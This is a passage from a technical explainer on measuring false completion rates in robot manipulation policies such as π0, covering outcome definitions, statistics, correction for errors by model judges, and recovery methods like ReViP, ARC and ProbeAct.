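| Add demonstrations of retries | More returns | More returns | Little change |
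| Execute fewer actions before the next image | Little change | Little change | More returns |

Most of the recovery studies have tested adding retries, which cannot distinguish reliance on joint readings from a lack of recovery examples. Removing the joint readings can distinguish them. The errors should also differ, since a policy without relevant training could freeze, wander or continue, whereas one that follows its joint readings should continue towards the basket. If long chunks are the cause, the arm should turn back after a delay of at most one execution horizon.

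A single experiment could test all three explanations. Researchers would train four versions of π0, with and without joint readings, and with either 50 demonstrations of retries or 50 extra ordinary ones. They would test each version executing 4, 8, 16 or 32 actions from each 50-action prediction. The simulator would release the object at different points during the carry, and researchers would record whether the arm continued, went back or did neither. All versions would need wrist cameras and relative hand motions, as in the pen task. Training each version several times would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

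A policy that had learned from retries might still go back for the object because of the gripper reading alone. Repeating the drops while replacing the live joint readings with ones recorded during a successful carry, as suggested for the cup experiment, would show whether the policy was using the images.

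## Calculating a false completion rate

Li and colleagues' suite records only whether an episode succeeded. To calculate a false completion rate, researchers also need to record what the arm did in failed episodes.

### Sorting the episodes

π0 has no "done" output, so the observer needs a rule based on its movements. In the basket tasks, the policy could count as having declared completion if, after the drop, it does either of the following:

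- commands the gripper to open while the hand is above the basket
- keeps the hand above the basket and moves it less than 1 cm in three seconds.

An arm that stops anywhere else has frozen. The gripper opening that causes the drop doesn't count, because the simulator forced it. If a system has its own stop signal, as *SEES* does, the observer can use that instead.

The thresholds of 1 cm and three seconds are arbitrary, so researchers should fix them before looking at the results and check them on ordinary episodes. Those episodes must run for a few seconds after the goal is met to show whether the policy comes to rest. The LIBERO set-up in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) ends each episode at the first success, so it can't show this.

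Each drop episode then has one of four outcomes at the time limit.

| Outcome | What the observer finds |
|---|---|
| Recovered | The object is in the basket |
| False completion | The policy has declared completion, but the object is elsewhere and the arm has not gone back for it |
| Froze | The arm has stopped somewhere other than above the basket |
| Still trying | The arm is still moving without having declared completion, or has gone back for the object |

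Under this scheme, a policy that opens its empty gripper over the basket and then retrieves the bottle has recovered. If a planner would start the next step as soon as the gripper opened, the first declaration should count instead.

Episodes in which the gripper never held the object should be counted separately, because nothing was dropped. A program can find many of them in the logs. *VLCP* labels a grasp as failed if the gripper is closed and within 13 cm of the object, but the object is still on the surface.

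### Two policies with the same success rate

Suppose two policies each face 100 drops. The numbers are invented.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 30 | 30 |
| False completion | 45 | 10 |
| Froze or still trying | 25 | 60 |
| Success rate | 30% | 30% |
| False completion rate | 45% | 10% |
| Share of declarations that are false | 60% | 25% |

With $R$ recoveries, $F$ false completions and $N$ other failures, the last two rows are

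$$\text{false completion rate} = \frac{F}{R+F+N}, \qquad \text{false share of declarations} = \frac{F}{R+F}.$$

The second formula assumes that the policy declared completion in every episode it recovered. It gives 45 out of 75 for policy A and 10 out of 40 for policy B.

The false completion rate is the chance that a drop ends in a false completion. The false share is more useful to a planner deciding whether to trust a "done", but the false share also depends on how often the policy recovers. A third policy with 10 false completions and 90 recoveries would have the same false completion rate as policy B, but only 10% of its declarations would be false.

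Neither number is enough alone. A policy that froze after every drop would have a false completion rate of zero. Policy B fails as often as policy A, but it usually doesn't declare completion when it fails, so a supervisor could notice that time had run out and start a retry. Publishing all the outcome counts lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

The choice of denominator makes a large difference in real data too. The false success claims that Lyu and colleagues counted occurred in 15% of failed attempts but made up 30% of all success claims.

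*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separately scored whether 20 AI models reached a goal and whether they reported it correctly. The models controlled an agent in simulated houses, and the agent had to end each of 1,000 episodes with a report on the state of the task. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each reached the required state in about 40% of episodes, but Doubao both reached it and reported correctly in 37.1% of all episodes, compared with only 17.4% for InternVL. InternVL often kept moving until it ran out of steps.

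Counting only these missed reports would hide false reports. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both usually reported the goals they reached, but Claude made a false report in 69.9% of episodes and Gemini in 24.6%. About 77% of Claude's reports were therefore false, compared with 30% of Gemini's.

### The same episodes without a drop

The first control repeats each episode from the same starting scene without the disturbance. It measures how often the policy normally completes the task and how often it falsely declares completion. If policy A had 5 false completions in 100 undisturbed episodes, the disturbance would account for about 40 of the 45 percentage points.

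This control also shows how much success a drop should cost. In the main real-robot results in *ReViP*, π0 succeeded in 15 of 20 ordinary trials (8 with the cup and 7 with the toy) and 7 of 20 with a drop. If every failure was a missed grasp, as in the earlier calculation, it should have succeeded in about

$$10\,(0.8^2 + 0.7^2) = 11.3$$

of the 20 drop trials. The observed 7 is lower, although with so few trials the gap could still be chance.

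(These counts replace the lower ones given earlier for the same two tasks. π0 also closed the drawer in 9 trials after placing the toy in 7, which implies at least two closings without the toy, not six. The paper's scores for each simulated task also replace the earlier estimates for swaps and relayout. π0 succeeded in 15% of swap episodes and 70% of relayout episodes, and π0-FAST in 40% and 84%.)

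It also helps to confirm that the disturbance took effect and was the same for each system. *LeCompass* (2026) compares a robot system with its recovery procedure on and off, using 837 pairs of episodes in which the gripper lost the object at the same step after the same disturbance. With recovery on, the robot was carrying the object again in 803 episodes and completed the task in 746. With recovery off, it was carrying the object again in 12 and never completed the task. Recording both stages shows that most failures without the procedure happened before the robot was carrying the object again.

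### Showing the drop to only one input

A real drop changes both the images and the gripper reading. The recorded readings suggested for the cup experiment can separate their effects. When the object has fallen, the policy receives a gripper reading recorded during a successful carry, or when the robot still holds the object, it receives one recorded during a real drop.

Only the gripper value needs replacing, because the arm's joints are in the same position whether or not the object has fallen. The substitution should end when the policy commands the gripper to open. Otherwise, the false reading could spoil the second grasp.

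Together with the ordinary and real-drop episodes, this gives four conditions. The last column contains invented results for policy A.

| Images show | Gripper reading suggests | Correct response | Goes on to the basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object held | Object held | Continue | 98% |
| Object gone | Object gone | Go back | 50% |
| Object gone | Object held | Go back | 85% |
| Object held | Object gone | Continue | 60% |

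The share of episodes in which the arm continues to the basket falls 13 points, from 98% to 85%, when only the images change, and 38 points, to 60%, when only the gripper reading changes. This policy would be responding about three times as strongly to the gripper reading as to the images. This result would be direct evidence of state-dominant bias, at least for the gripper reading. It would not show how much weight the policy gives to the arm's posture, which is the same in all four conditions.

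### Time to the first corrective motion

The recovery delay distinguishes a policy that turns back at once from one that turns back only at the basket, even if both eventually recover. It runs from the drop to the start of the first movement that brings the hand back within, say, 5 cm of the object. A delay of up to one execution horizon, which is 0.8 seconds for π0 on the UR5e, may be just the wait for the next image.

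Some arms never turn back, and leaving them out would make the policy look quicker than it is. For example, in Chen, Fang and colleagues' results, agents that reported correctly took only 0.9 to 1.9 steps on average to do so after reaching the goal, for all ten models examined closely. Yet InternVL ran out of steps without reporting in 201 of the 399 episodes in which it had reached the goal. A median over all episodes avoids this problem if it counts an arm that never turns back as having an infinite delay. If more than half never turn back, the median is infinite, and the share that do turn back is more useful.

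### How many episodes

Percentages should be reported with their counts and uncertainty intervals. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. The first policy's success rate is 19 percentage points higher, but there is still an 11% chance that the second policy is better.

A common choice is the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) uses it for real-robot results. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ episodes, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

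$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

| | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A, false completion rate | 45 of 100 | 36–55% |
| Policy B, false completion rate | 10 of 100 | 6–17% |
| Policy A, false share of declarations | 45 of 75 | 49–70% |
| Policy B, false share of declarations | 10 of 40 | 14–40% |

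With only ten trials, a result of 4 out of 10 would have an interval of 17% to 69%.

Both policies should face the same starting scenes and drops, so that McNemar's test can compare them on the pairs of episodes in which they behaved differently. Suppose policy A alone falsely completed 38 episodes, policy B alone falsely completed 3, and both did so in 7. If the policies were equally prone to false completion, the 41 episodes in which only one did so should split about evenly, and 38 to 3 is far too uneven to be chance. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that measuring a single rate to within ten points takes about 100 real trials, while detecting a 20-point difference between two policies takes 57 matched pairs. A claim about unfamiliar objects also requires testing many different objects, not just running many trials.

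### When the simulator is the judge

A simulator tracks the position of every object, but its goal predicate, the code that checks for success, can still be wrong. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, searched for such errors in 142 tasks from three benchmarks. A language model compared each task's instruction with its goal predicate, predicted situations that the predicate would misjudge, and recreated them in the simulator. A second model judged the images without seeing the code. This revealed 61 defects in 49 tasks. Of these defects, 40 caused the code to accept unfinished work, and 21 caused it to reject work that satisfied the instruction. For one policy, the original and corrected predicates disagreed on 9.1% of episodes.

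Errors in the test would distort the false completion rate. A false completion counts as a recovery if the test accepts unfinished work, and a true completion counts as a false one if the test rejects finished work.

One of the faulty tests counted a computer mouse as placed on its stand while the gripper was still holding it 21 cm above. The test relied on the command to open the gripper, which the policy had sent before the fingers let go. The command is a reasonable sign that the policy is declaring completion, but the goal test should use the physical scene. Song and colleagues' corrected tests check whether the fingers are still pressing on the object and require success to last for one second, which excludes a tower of blocks that is already toppling.

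*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) did not include LIBERO among the three benchmarks, but it notes that a later version, LIBERO-X, adds a predicate to remove false positives in LIBERO's test of whether an object is inside a container. Six of the eight False-Completion tasks end with an object in a basket, so this test is worth checking when rebuilding them.

The rate also depends on when the goal is tested. *OpenRUA* (2026) counts an episode as successful if the goal is true at any step, even if the object later falls out. For a false completion rate, the goal should be tested at the end of the episode or, if the first declaration of completion counts, just after that declaration.

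Borderline placements need care because a goal predicate gives only a yes or no, as *No Free Checker* (2026) points out. *SPECOLA* (2026) describes a tool that also measures how far each episode was from the threshold, which shows how many results would change if the threshold moved.

### When a model judges real robots

On a real robot, a person or a vision-language model has to decide whether the object reached its goal. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well models do this, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. Of these attempts, 1,597 were on real robots and the rest were in simulation. Thirteen models received the instruction and the recording and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

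The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: the successes a judge correctly identifies and the failures it correctly identifies. Guessing gives 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77 over the 13 sources that contained both outcomes. Plain accuracy can be misleading. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on recordings of which 80% were failures. In *FailBench*, on a balanced set, it correctly labelled all 30 failures but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

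Judges did worst when success depended on contact, such as whether a part was properly seated. No model exceeded 0.60 on a set of assembly tasks, whereas the best reached 0.95 on one set of everyday manipulation tasks. Navasardyan and colleagues also looked through some of the errors by hand. Their impression, which they did not check by counting cases, was that the models usually detected when a robot had picked up the wrong object but often missed slipped grasps and grippers that had closed on nothing.

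When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to answer "success". In one recording, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, which stayed empty for the rest of the video. Gemma-4-31B still judged the attempt successful and wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. This is the same kind of failure as the dropped bottle, so a model judge could miss many of the cases a false completion rate is meant to count.

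Cropping the recording to the region that shows the outcome raised Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, while the best model alone scored 0.76 at about a third of the cost.

*FailBench* did not test the strongest models of late 2026, but the newer judges in *RUIBench* also missed a substantial share of false completion claims.

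### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a model judges policy A's 75 declarations, and that it recognises 80% of successes and 74% of failures. Its balanced accuracy is then 0.77, the same as the best score in *FailBench*. Of the 45 false declarations, it correctly labels 33.3 as false on average. Of the 30 true ones, it wrongly labels 6 as false. The measured false share is

$$\frac{45(0.74) + 30(0.20)}{75} = \frac{39.3}{75} = 52.4\%$$

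instead of 60%.

If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true share. Let $q_1$ be the share of successes it recognises, $q_0$ the share of failures it recognises, $f$ the true false share and $m$ the measured one. Then

$$m = q_0 f + (1-q_1)(1-f),$$

and solving for $f$ gives

$$f = \frac{m - (1-q_1)}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.524 - 0.20}{0.54} = 0.60.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent formula to estimate the share of correct answers when a language model grades them.

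The same judge would make policy B look worse than it is, labeling 13.4 of its 40 declarations as false, or 33.5% instead of 25%. The gap between the policies would shrink from 35 points to about 19. With these error rates, the judge overestimates any false share below about 43% and underestimates any above it.

In practice, $q_0$ and $q_1$ also have to be estimated, by having people label some recordings that the model has judged. If those recordings include $m_0$ failures and $m_1$ successes, and the model judges $n$ declarations, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an approximate variance of

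$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat f) \approx \frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n} + f^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + (1-f)^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

With 50 labelled failures and 50 labelled successes, policy A's corrected share would be 60%, plus or minus 26 points. If people judged all 75 declarations, the margin would be about 11 points, with fewer recordings to label. A model judge becomes worthwhile only with many more episodes. Even then, 100 labelled recordings would leave a margin of about 16 points, however many episodes the model judged. Labelling more failures than successes would reduce that margin, because uncertainty about $q_0$ contributes more to the error.

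*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak. The denominator $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ is 0.54 for the judge in the example, but 0.20 for a judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.60, the best score on the assembly tasks. Dividing by 0.20 multiplies any error in the measured share by five.

The labelled recordings should come from the same task and camera set-up as the test, since the same model's accuracy varies widely between sources. They should also include each policy's declarations. If one policy leaves the bottle in plain view on the table and another leaves it hidden behind the basket, the judge would miss more of the second policy's false completions. Using one pair of error rates for both policies would then make the second look better than it is.

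## Adding a visual check on progress

Besides judging recordings afterwards, a vision-language model can examine the scene while the robot is working, early enough to change what the arm does next. Li and colleagues add such a check to π0 and call the resulting policy ReViP. They keep the joint readings, because masking them had lowered ordinary success in the cup experiment, and try to give the visual evidence more influence.

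### From a scene description to changed features

ReViP adds two parts to π0. One is an observer, a separate vision-language model (Qwen2.5-VL) whose weights stay fixed. It receives the instruction and a third-person image of the workspace, but no joint readings. It is prompted to describe the condition of each relevant object, what would complete each stage of the task, and the robot's current stage.

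The policy receives the observer's internal features, not its words. ReViP takes the hidden states $\text{TSO}_L$ from the observer's last layer, pools them into one vector and projects that vector to a suitable size:

$$z_t = \operatorname{Proj}\big(\operatorname{Pool}(\text{TSO}_L(I_t, \ell))\big).$$

The other added part is a small two-layer network $h$. It converts $z_t$ into a scale $\gamma_t$ and a shift $\beta_t$ for each feature of π0's image and instruction tokens $P_t$:

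$$[\gamma_t, \beta_t] = h(z_t), \qquad \tilde P_t = P_t + \alpha\,(\gamma_t \odot P_t + \beta_t).$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature, and $\alpha$ is a learned strength. The full formula also blanks out unused tokens. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a feature with value 2, scale 0.4 and shift −0.2 becomes $2 + 0.5(0.8 - 0.2) = 2.3$. The scales and shifts start close to zero, so ReViP behaves almost exactly like π0 at the start of training.

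In Li and colleagues' example, the arm drops the cream cheese while carrying it to the basket. The observer's evidence becomes "Cream cheese is not grasped by the robot arm", and the stage becomes "Locating the cream cheese on the floor." This changes the vector $z_t$, which in turn changes the scales and shifts applied to the image and instruction tokens. π0's action module receives the altered tokens, and the arm should turn back for the cheese.

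ReViP leaves the state token unchanged. It adds the token after the scaling and shifting, and the action tokens can still attend to it as freely as they do in π0. So the method doesn't weaken the joint readings, which still match a normal carry apart from the gripper value. Any rebalancing has to come from the image and instruction tokens becoming more useful or more prominent.

The scales and shifts are also the same for every token, so they can't pick out the image patch where the cheese landed. The policy still has to locate the cheese from the ordinary image features, unless the single vector encodes its location.

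The demonstrations used to train ReViP contain no drops, but the policy may still respond sensibly to one. Li and colleagues ran the observer on every step of these demonstrations beforehand. At the start of each one, the cheese was not yet in the gripper and the demonstrator reached for it. After a drop, the observer's description should resemble those early descriptions, so the policy receives a familiar signal associated with reaching. This explanation is plausible, but Li and colleagues do not test it.

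The observer runs once per action chunk, in parallel with the policy. On an H100, a data-centre graphics card, ReViP takes 62.4 milliseconds per prediction with the 3-billion-parameter observer, compared with 44.6 milliseconds for π0. A model of that size would normally take much longer than the 18-millisecond difference to write a full description, so if the observer writes one, the policy must often be using a description of an earlier image. Li and colleagues do not report how old the description is, or how long the 72-billion-parameter observer takes.

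### Scores on the benchmark and the real robot

In the False-Completion suite, the simulator forces drops and moves objects. ReViP averages 59% on the suite with the small observer and 62% with the large one, compared with 36% for π0.

| Tasks | π0 | π0-FAST | ReViP, 3B observer | ReViP, 72B observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five drops | 37.6% | 36.8% | 62.4% | 65.2% |
| Two swaps | 15% | 40% | 37% | 39% |
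| One relayout | 70% | 84% | 84% | 88% |
| All eight | 36% | 44% | 59% | 62% |

(These scores also replace the earlier estimate that π0-FAST recovered from more drops than π0. The two are about equal.)

ReViP's advantage over π0-FAST came almost entirely from the drops. On the swaps, ReViP did slightly worse than π0-FAST with either observer. π0-FAST also did better with the bowl that falls inside the cabinet, succeeding in 58% of episodes against ReViP's 46% and 42%. The improvement on the cream cheese was smaller than the example suggests, because π0 already succeeded in 78% of those episodes, compared with 92% for ReViP. On the salad dressing, the improvement over π0 was much larger, from 26% to 66%.

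Nearly all the task scores are even percentages, which suggests 50 episodes per task. If so, the gap between π0 and ReViP is far too large to be chance, but the gap between the two observers could be chance, since its 95% interval is roughly −4 to +10 points.

On the real arm, ReViP averages 88% and π0 62%, with ten trials for each of five scores.

| Real-robot score | π0 | ReViP |
|---|---|---|
| Cup into box | 8 | 10 |
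| Cup into box, with drop | 4 | 8 |
| Toy into drawer | 7 | 9 |
| Closing the drawer | 9 | 10 |
| Toy into drawer, with drop | 3 | 7 |

The average includes closing the drawer, which a robot can do without the toy inside. In the two drop tests alone, ReViP succeeded in 15 of 20 trials and π0 in 7. A gap this large would arise by chance in about one in 40 comparisons.

Part of that gap reflects ReViP's better ordinary handling. Without a drop, ReViP succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and π0 in 15. By the earlier calculation, which assumes every failure is a missed grasp, ReViP should have succeeded in about 18 of the 20 drop trials and π0 in about 11. ReViP fell short of that by about 3 trials and π0 by about 4. There were too few trials to show that ReViP is better at noticing a drop, rather than just better at grasping.

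ReViP also raised success in simulation, from 85.2% to 89.8% on LIBERO-Long, or 92.2% with the large observer. It raised π0's average success from 10% to 21% on four RoboTwin tasks with altered lighting, clutter and table heights. None of these tests involves a forced drop, so the observer seems to help with manipulation in general.

Li and colleagues also added the same parts to π0.5. Success on the five drop tasks rose from 54.4% to 68.2%, and on LIBERO-Long from 92.4% to 95.8%. The gain on the drop tasks is about half of π0's, but it shows that the method can help more than one policy.

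### What the ablations leave open

Li and colleagues tried two other vision-language models as the observer. The suite average was 55% with LLaVA-1.5-7B and 57% with InternVL2.5-8B, so the choice made little difference overall. InternVL's 64.8% on drops was close to the 65.2% of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it averaged only 24% on swaps, compared with Qwen's 39%. It may be harder for the observer to tell butter from cream cheese than to see that something has fallen.

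On the drop tasks, the added signal raised success, but setting its strength $\alpha$ too high reduced the gain. Success was 38.6% at $\alpha = 0$, 56.4% at 0.25, 62.4% at 0.5 and 46.8% at 1, and it reached 65.2% when the policy learned the value. The score at $\alpha = 0$ is close to π0's 37.6%, which makes sense because the formula then gives back π0's own tokens.

But the ablation doesn't show that visual evidence causes the gain, because setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes both the evidence and the extra network. A large pretrained model might also help without detecting the drop, by supplying a richer representation of the instruction or a rough guide to the stage of the task. One control would train the same added parts on vectors computed from the instruction alone. Another would keep the trained policy but, after each drop, give it the vector recorded during a successful carry. If ReViP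 then went back for the object no more often than π0, the gain would come from the observer's view of the drop.

Li and colleagues do not report how often the observer is wrong, either. Such errors are a concern because the models tested in *FailBench* often missed slipped grasps and tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear. If the observer wrongly described the cheese as held, the policy would be even more likely to continue to the basket.

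Most importantly, the ReViP results don't include false completion rates. ReViP fails in about 38% of drop episodes with the small observer, and in those episodes the robot may have missed its second grasp or gone on to the basket empty-handed. Repeating the cup experiment with ReViP would be the obvious test, but Li and colleagues report no such trials.

### Making a policy use the text

A policy can learn to ignore an added description if the images and instruction already predict the demonstrator's actions. In *PARC*, for example, Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 only on accurate descriptions, and its predictions changed little when they then gave it a contradictory description of the same scene.

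Their method, ARC, supplies the description as ordinary text. They used two commercial models to write about 1.2 million short paragraphs for moments in DROID, a public collection of real-robot demonstrations. Each paragraph covers the state of the scene, why it matters, the effect the robot should produce, the next action, what to avoid and whether the task is complete. They then fine-tuned π0.5 to predict the demonstrated actions from the images, the instruction and the paragraph.

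In about 5% of training samples, they replaced the paragraph with one that contradicted the demonstration, such as an instruction not to grasp the target. For these samples the policy pays a penalty if its predicted actions $\hat a^-$ stay close to the demonstrated ones $a$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cf}} = \max\big(0,\; 0.3 - \text{MAE}(\hat a^-, a)\big)^2,$$

where MAE is the average absolute difference, in rescaled action units. A difference of 0.1 costs 0.04, and a difference of 0.3 or more costs nothing. The term teaches the policy that the text can change the right action, although it doesn't teach which other action to take. ReViP has no comparable term.

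In one of their labelled demonstrations, the task is to put a marker in a pot. When the gripper holds the marker directly in front of the pot, the text still describes the task as incomplete because the marker is in the gripper. It describes the task as complete, and recommends withdrawing or stopping, only when the marker is visibly inside the pot. Completion therefore depends on where the marker is, not just on whether the arm is in its usual final posture. However, this demonstration succeeded, so it does not show how the text would describe a marker that had fallen.

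While the robot runs, an external vision-language model writes a new paragraph from the current camera images. In one real-robot episode, it wrote about one paragraph a second while the robot took 15 actions a second. The policy always uses the latest paragraph, which adds only about 10 milliseconds to the control loop. If the robot drops an object, however, the text may not mention it until the next paragraph arrives. The word "complete" is one more input from which the policy predicts its actions, and does not directly stop the robot.

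On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, π0.5's success rate rose from 28.0% to 45.3% with the standard instructions and from 15.2% to 45.1% with vague ones. On MolmoSpaces, another simulated benchmark, it rose from 17.8% to 45.0%. On a real arm, with three attempts at each task, it rose by 82.2 percentage points. The real tasks require reasoning, such as finding what lies under a lid or putting every fruit except the orange into a bowl, so working out what to do probably accounts for much of this gain.

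Puthumanaillam and colleagues also describe better recovery from errors, with failed actions followed by corrected attempts. They do not count these recoveries or measure how often the external model wrongly writes that a task is complete. ARC may well reduce false completion, but its published results don't show by how much.

### Catching an empty grasp from the gripper

A system can also use explicit rules to detect a failed grasp and take over from the policy when it finds one. *ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this with OpenVLA-OFT, without changing the model's weights. The rules use the gripper's width, the hand's position and the objects' estimated positions.

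A small network, called a probe, predicts the positions of the relevant objects from the features that OpenVLA-OFT computes for its image tokens at the eighth layer. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on 50,000 examples with true positions from the simulator. A tracking step then matches each new set of predictions to the previous one, so that each position stays assigned to the right object.

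Three events count as a failed grasp or a drop:

- the gripper closes to its minimum width, so nothing is between the fingers
- the hand rises but the object stays where it was
- the gripper suddenly closes to its minimum width while the arm is carrying something.

After a first failure, the system pushes the hand back and lets the policy try again. If the policy fails again in the same area, the system places an invisible sphere of radius $r$ around the point of failure $c$. For a hand at position $x$, it computes

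$$h(x) = \lVert x - c\rVert^2 - r^2,$$

which is positive outside the sphere. Whenever the policy's next movement would approach the sphere too fast, the system changes it by the smallest amount that prevents this. The policy then has to approach from somewhere else, and can't repeat the same mistaken reach indefinitely.

On LIBERO-Plus, success rose from 69.6% to 74.1%. The largest gains came with altered starting postures (31.9% to 40.3%) and camera positions (56.4% to 63.8%). Zhang and colleagues also break down results for 2,591 tasks based on LIBERO-Goal. The policy succeeded both with and without their system on 1,643 tasks, failed both ways on 724, and succeeded only with the system on 151. The remaining 73 must be tasks that the policy completed alone but failed with the system running. The system therefore rescued about 17% of the policy's failures and spoiled about 4% of its successes.

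A further test compares the object location read from the policy's features with where the gripper closes. In failed episodes with rearranged objects, the gripper first closed 34.9 cm from the target on average, while the probe, using features from the same run of the network, was off by only 10 to 12 cm. The features therefore contained much better information about the object's location than the policy's actions reflected. This fits the idea that policies underuse visual evidence, but it does not show that joint readings are the reason, because a policy that had memorised its movements would produce the same gap.

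*ProbeAct* uses state to detect the failure that Li and colleagues attribute to state. Two of its three rules depend on the gripper's width. State can therefore provide clear, immediate evidence that the robot has lost the object, without a second model or an unobstructed view. A policy that continues to the basket anyway may be relying heavily on the arm's posture while failing to use the gripper's width. If so, "too much weight on state" is too crude a diagnosis. Removing state altogether would discard one of the quickest signs of a drop, so it might work better to train the policy to recognize an unusually narrow grip as that sign.

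The gripper is a limited sensor. A thin object can leave the fingers almost closed, so the rules might mistake a good grasp for an empty one. The third rule could also miss the forced drops in the False-Completion suite at first, because the simulator opens the gripper and the width increases. Even when the gripper shows that the object is gone, the system still needs the probe or the policy's own vision to find it. Zhang and colleagues tested only in simulation and do not report separate results for drops.

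### Retracing the path after a predicted failure

In Landeg and Tambe's method, a small network estimates the probability of failure from features the frozen policy has already computed. Its only training labels are whether earlier runs of the same policy succeeded, and it has no explicit test for an empty gripper. When the probability passes a threshold, the arm retreats by reversing its recorded motion. The gripper commands also run in reverse, so a long enough retreat reopens the gripper.

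On LIBERO-Long, retreating raised success from 61.0% to 68.4% for SmolVLA, from 85.3% to 92.4% for π0-FAST and from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5. The policies had twice the usual number of steps both with and without retreating, so these gains are in addition to the 2.3 to 3.7 points that the extra time alone had added.

False alarms limit how much such a method can help a policy that is already good. Landeg and Tambe checked the network on 2,772 runs of π0.5, of which 135 failed. At a threshold of 0.99, it flagged 80% of the failures and 2.0% of the successes. Because far more runs succeeded than failed, those rates amount to about 108 correct alarms and 53 false ones. At a threshold of 0.9, it flagged 96% of failures and 6.1% of successes, and more than half of the alarms were false.

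Whether retreating pays depends on how often it ruins a run that would have succeeded. If a policy succeeds with probability $S$ and fails with probability $F$, and the method rescues a share $c$ of failures but spoils a share $b$ of successes, success changes by

$$cF - bS.$$

On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 succeeds 99.2% of the time, so a visual check that spoiled 1% of those successes would lower the success rate even if it rescued every failure. Results on the three shorter suites were accordingly mixed, with small losses in three of nine cases. Poor settings also hurt performance on LIBERO-Long, where longer retreats at a threshold of 0.9 lowered π0.5's success rate from 94.7% to 92.8%.

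After a drop, retracing the path would bring the arm back to a posture from which the policy normally reaches for the bottle, so the joint readings would no longer suggest a carry in progress. But the bottle would still be where it landed, and the policy would have to find it there. Landeg and Tambe note that their method doesn't put displaced objects back, and they tested it only in simulation.

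### Deciding when a step is finished

In a system with a planner, a check on progress can also decide when the VLA has finished its current step. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, a Google DeepMind study, compares three ways to decide when to return control to the planner: an eight-second timer, the planner's prediction of how long each step will take, and a vision-language model used as a success detector. Each result is an average over five simulated tasks with 200 trials each.

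| Control returns | Short tasks | Long tasks | Tasks that need reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8 seconds | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| After the predicted time | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |
| When the detector reports success | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |

The detector helped most on tasks that need reasoning. Its 5-point lead over the timer on long tasks is less certain, because the study's comparison of memory lengths lists 58.2% for what appears to be the same timer set-up. The detector also had an advantage because it received information from the simulator along with the images, such as which objects were touching. A real robot has no such record of contacts. The detector's prompt counted an object as "in" a container only if the object touched the container and not the gripper.

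To see how accurate a detector has to be, the researchers corrupted its answers at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. Performance did not fall at 10%, but at higher rates false reports of success reduced it drastically, probably because the planner moved on to the next command too early. Missed successes did much less harm. However, the researchers introduced each error independently, so the detector usually recognized a missed success at the next check. A real detector may repeat the same error at every check, for example when its view into a basket is blocked.

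A version of the detector that doesn't use simulator information ran on a real two-armed robot as part of a larger system. That system placed 12 of 15 pieces of fruit on the matching plates, compared with 9 for a simpler planner and 3 for the VLA alone. The systems differed in several ways, so the detector's share of the improvement is unknown.

If the arm drops the bottle, an accurate detector would keep the planner from treating the step as done, but it would not by itself get the arm moving again. If the VLA has stopped over the basket and the detector keeps outputting "no", the VLA stays in control until something else ends the step. A time limit would solve this, because the planner would then receive a new image showing the bottle on the table and could issue a new command to pick it up.
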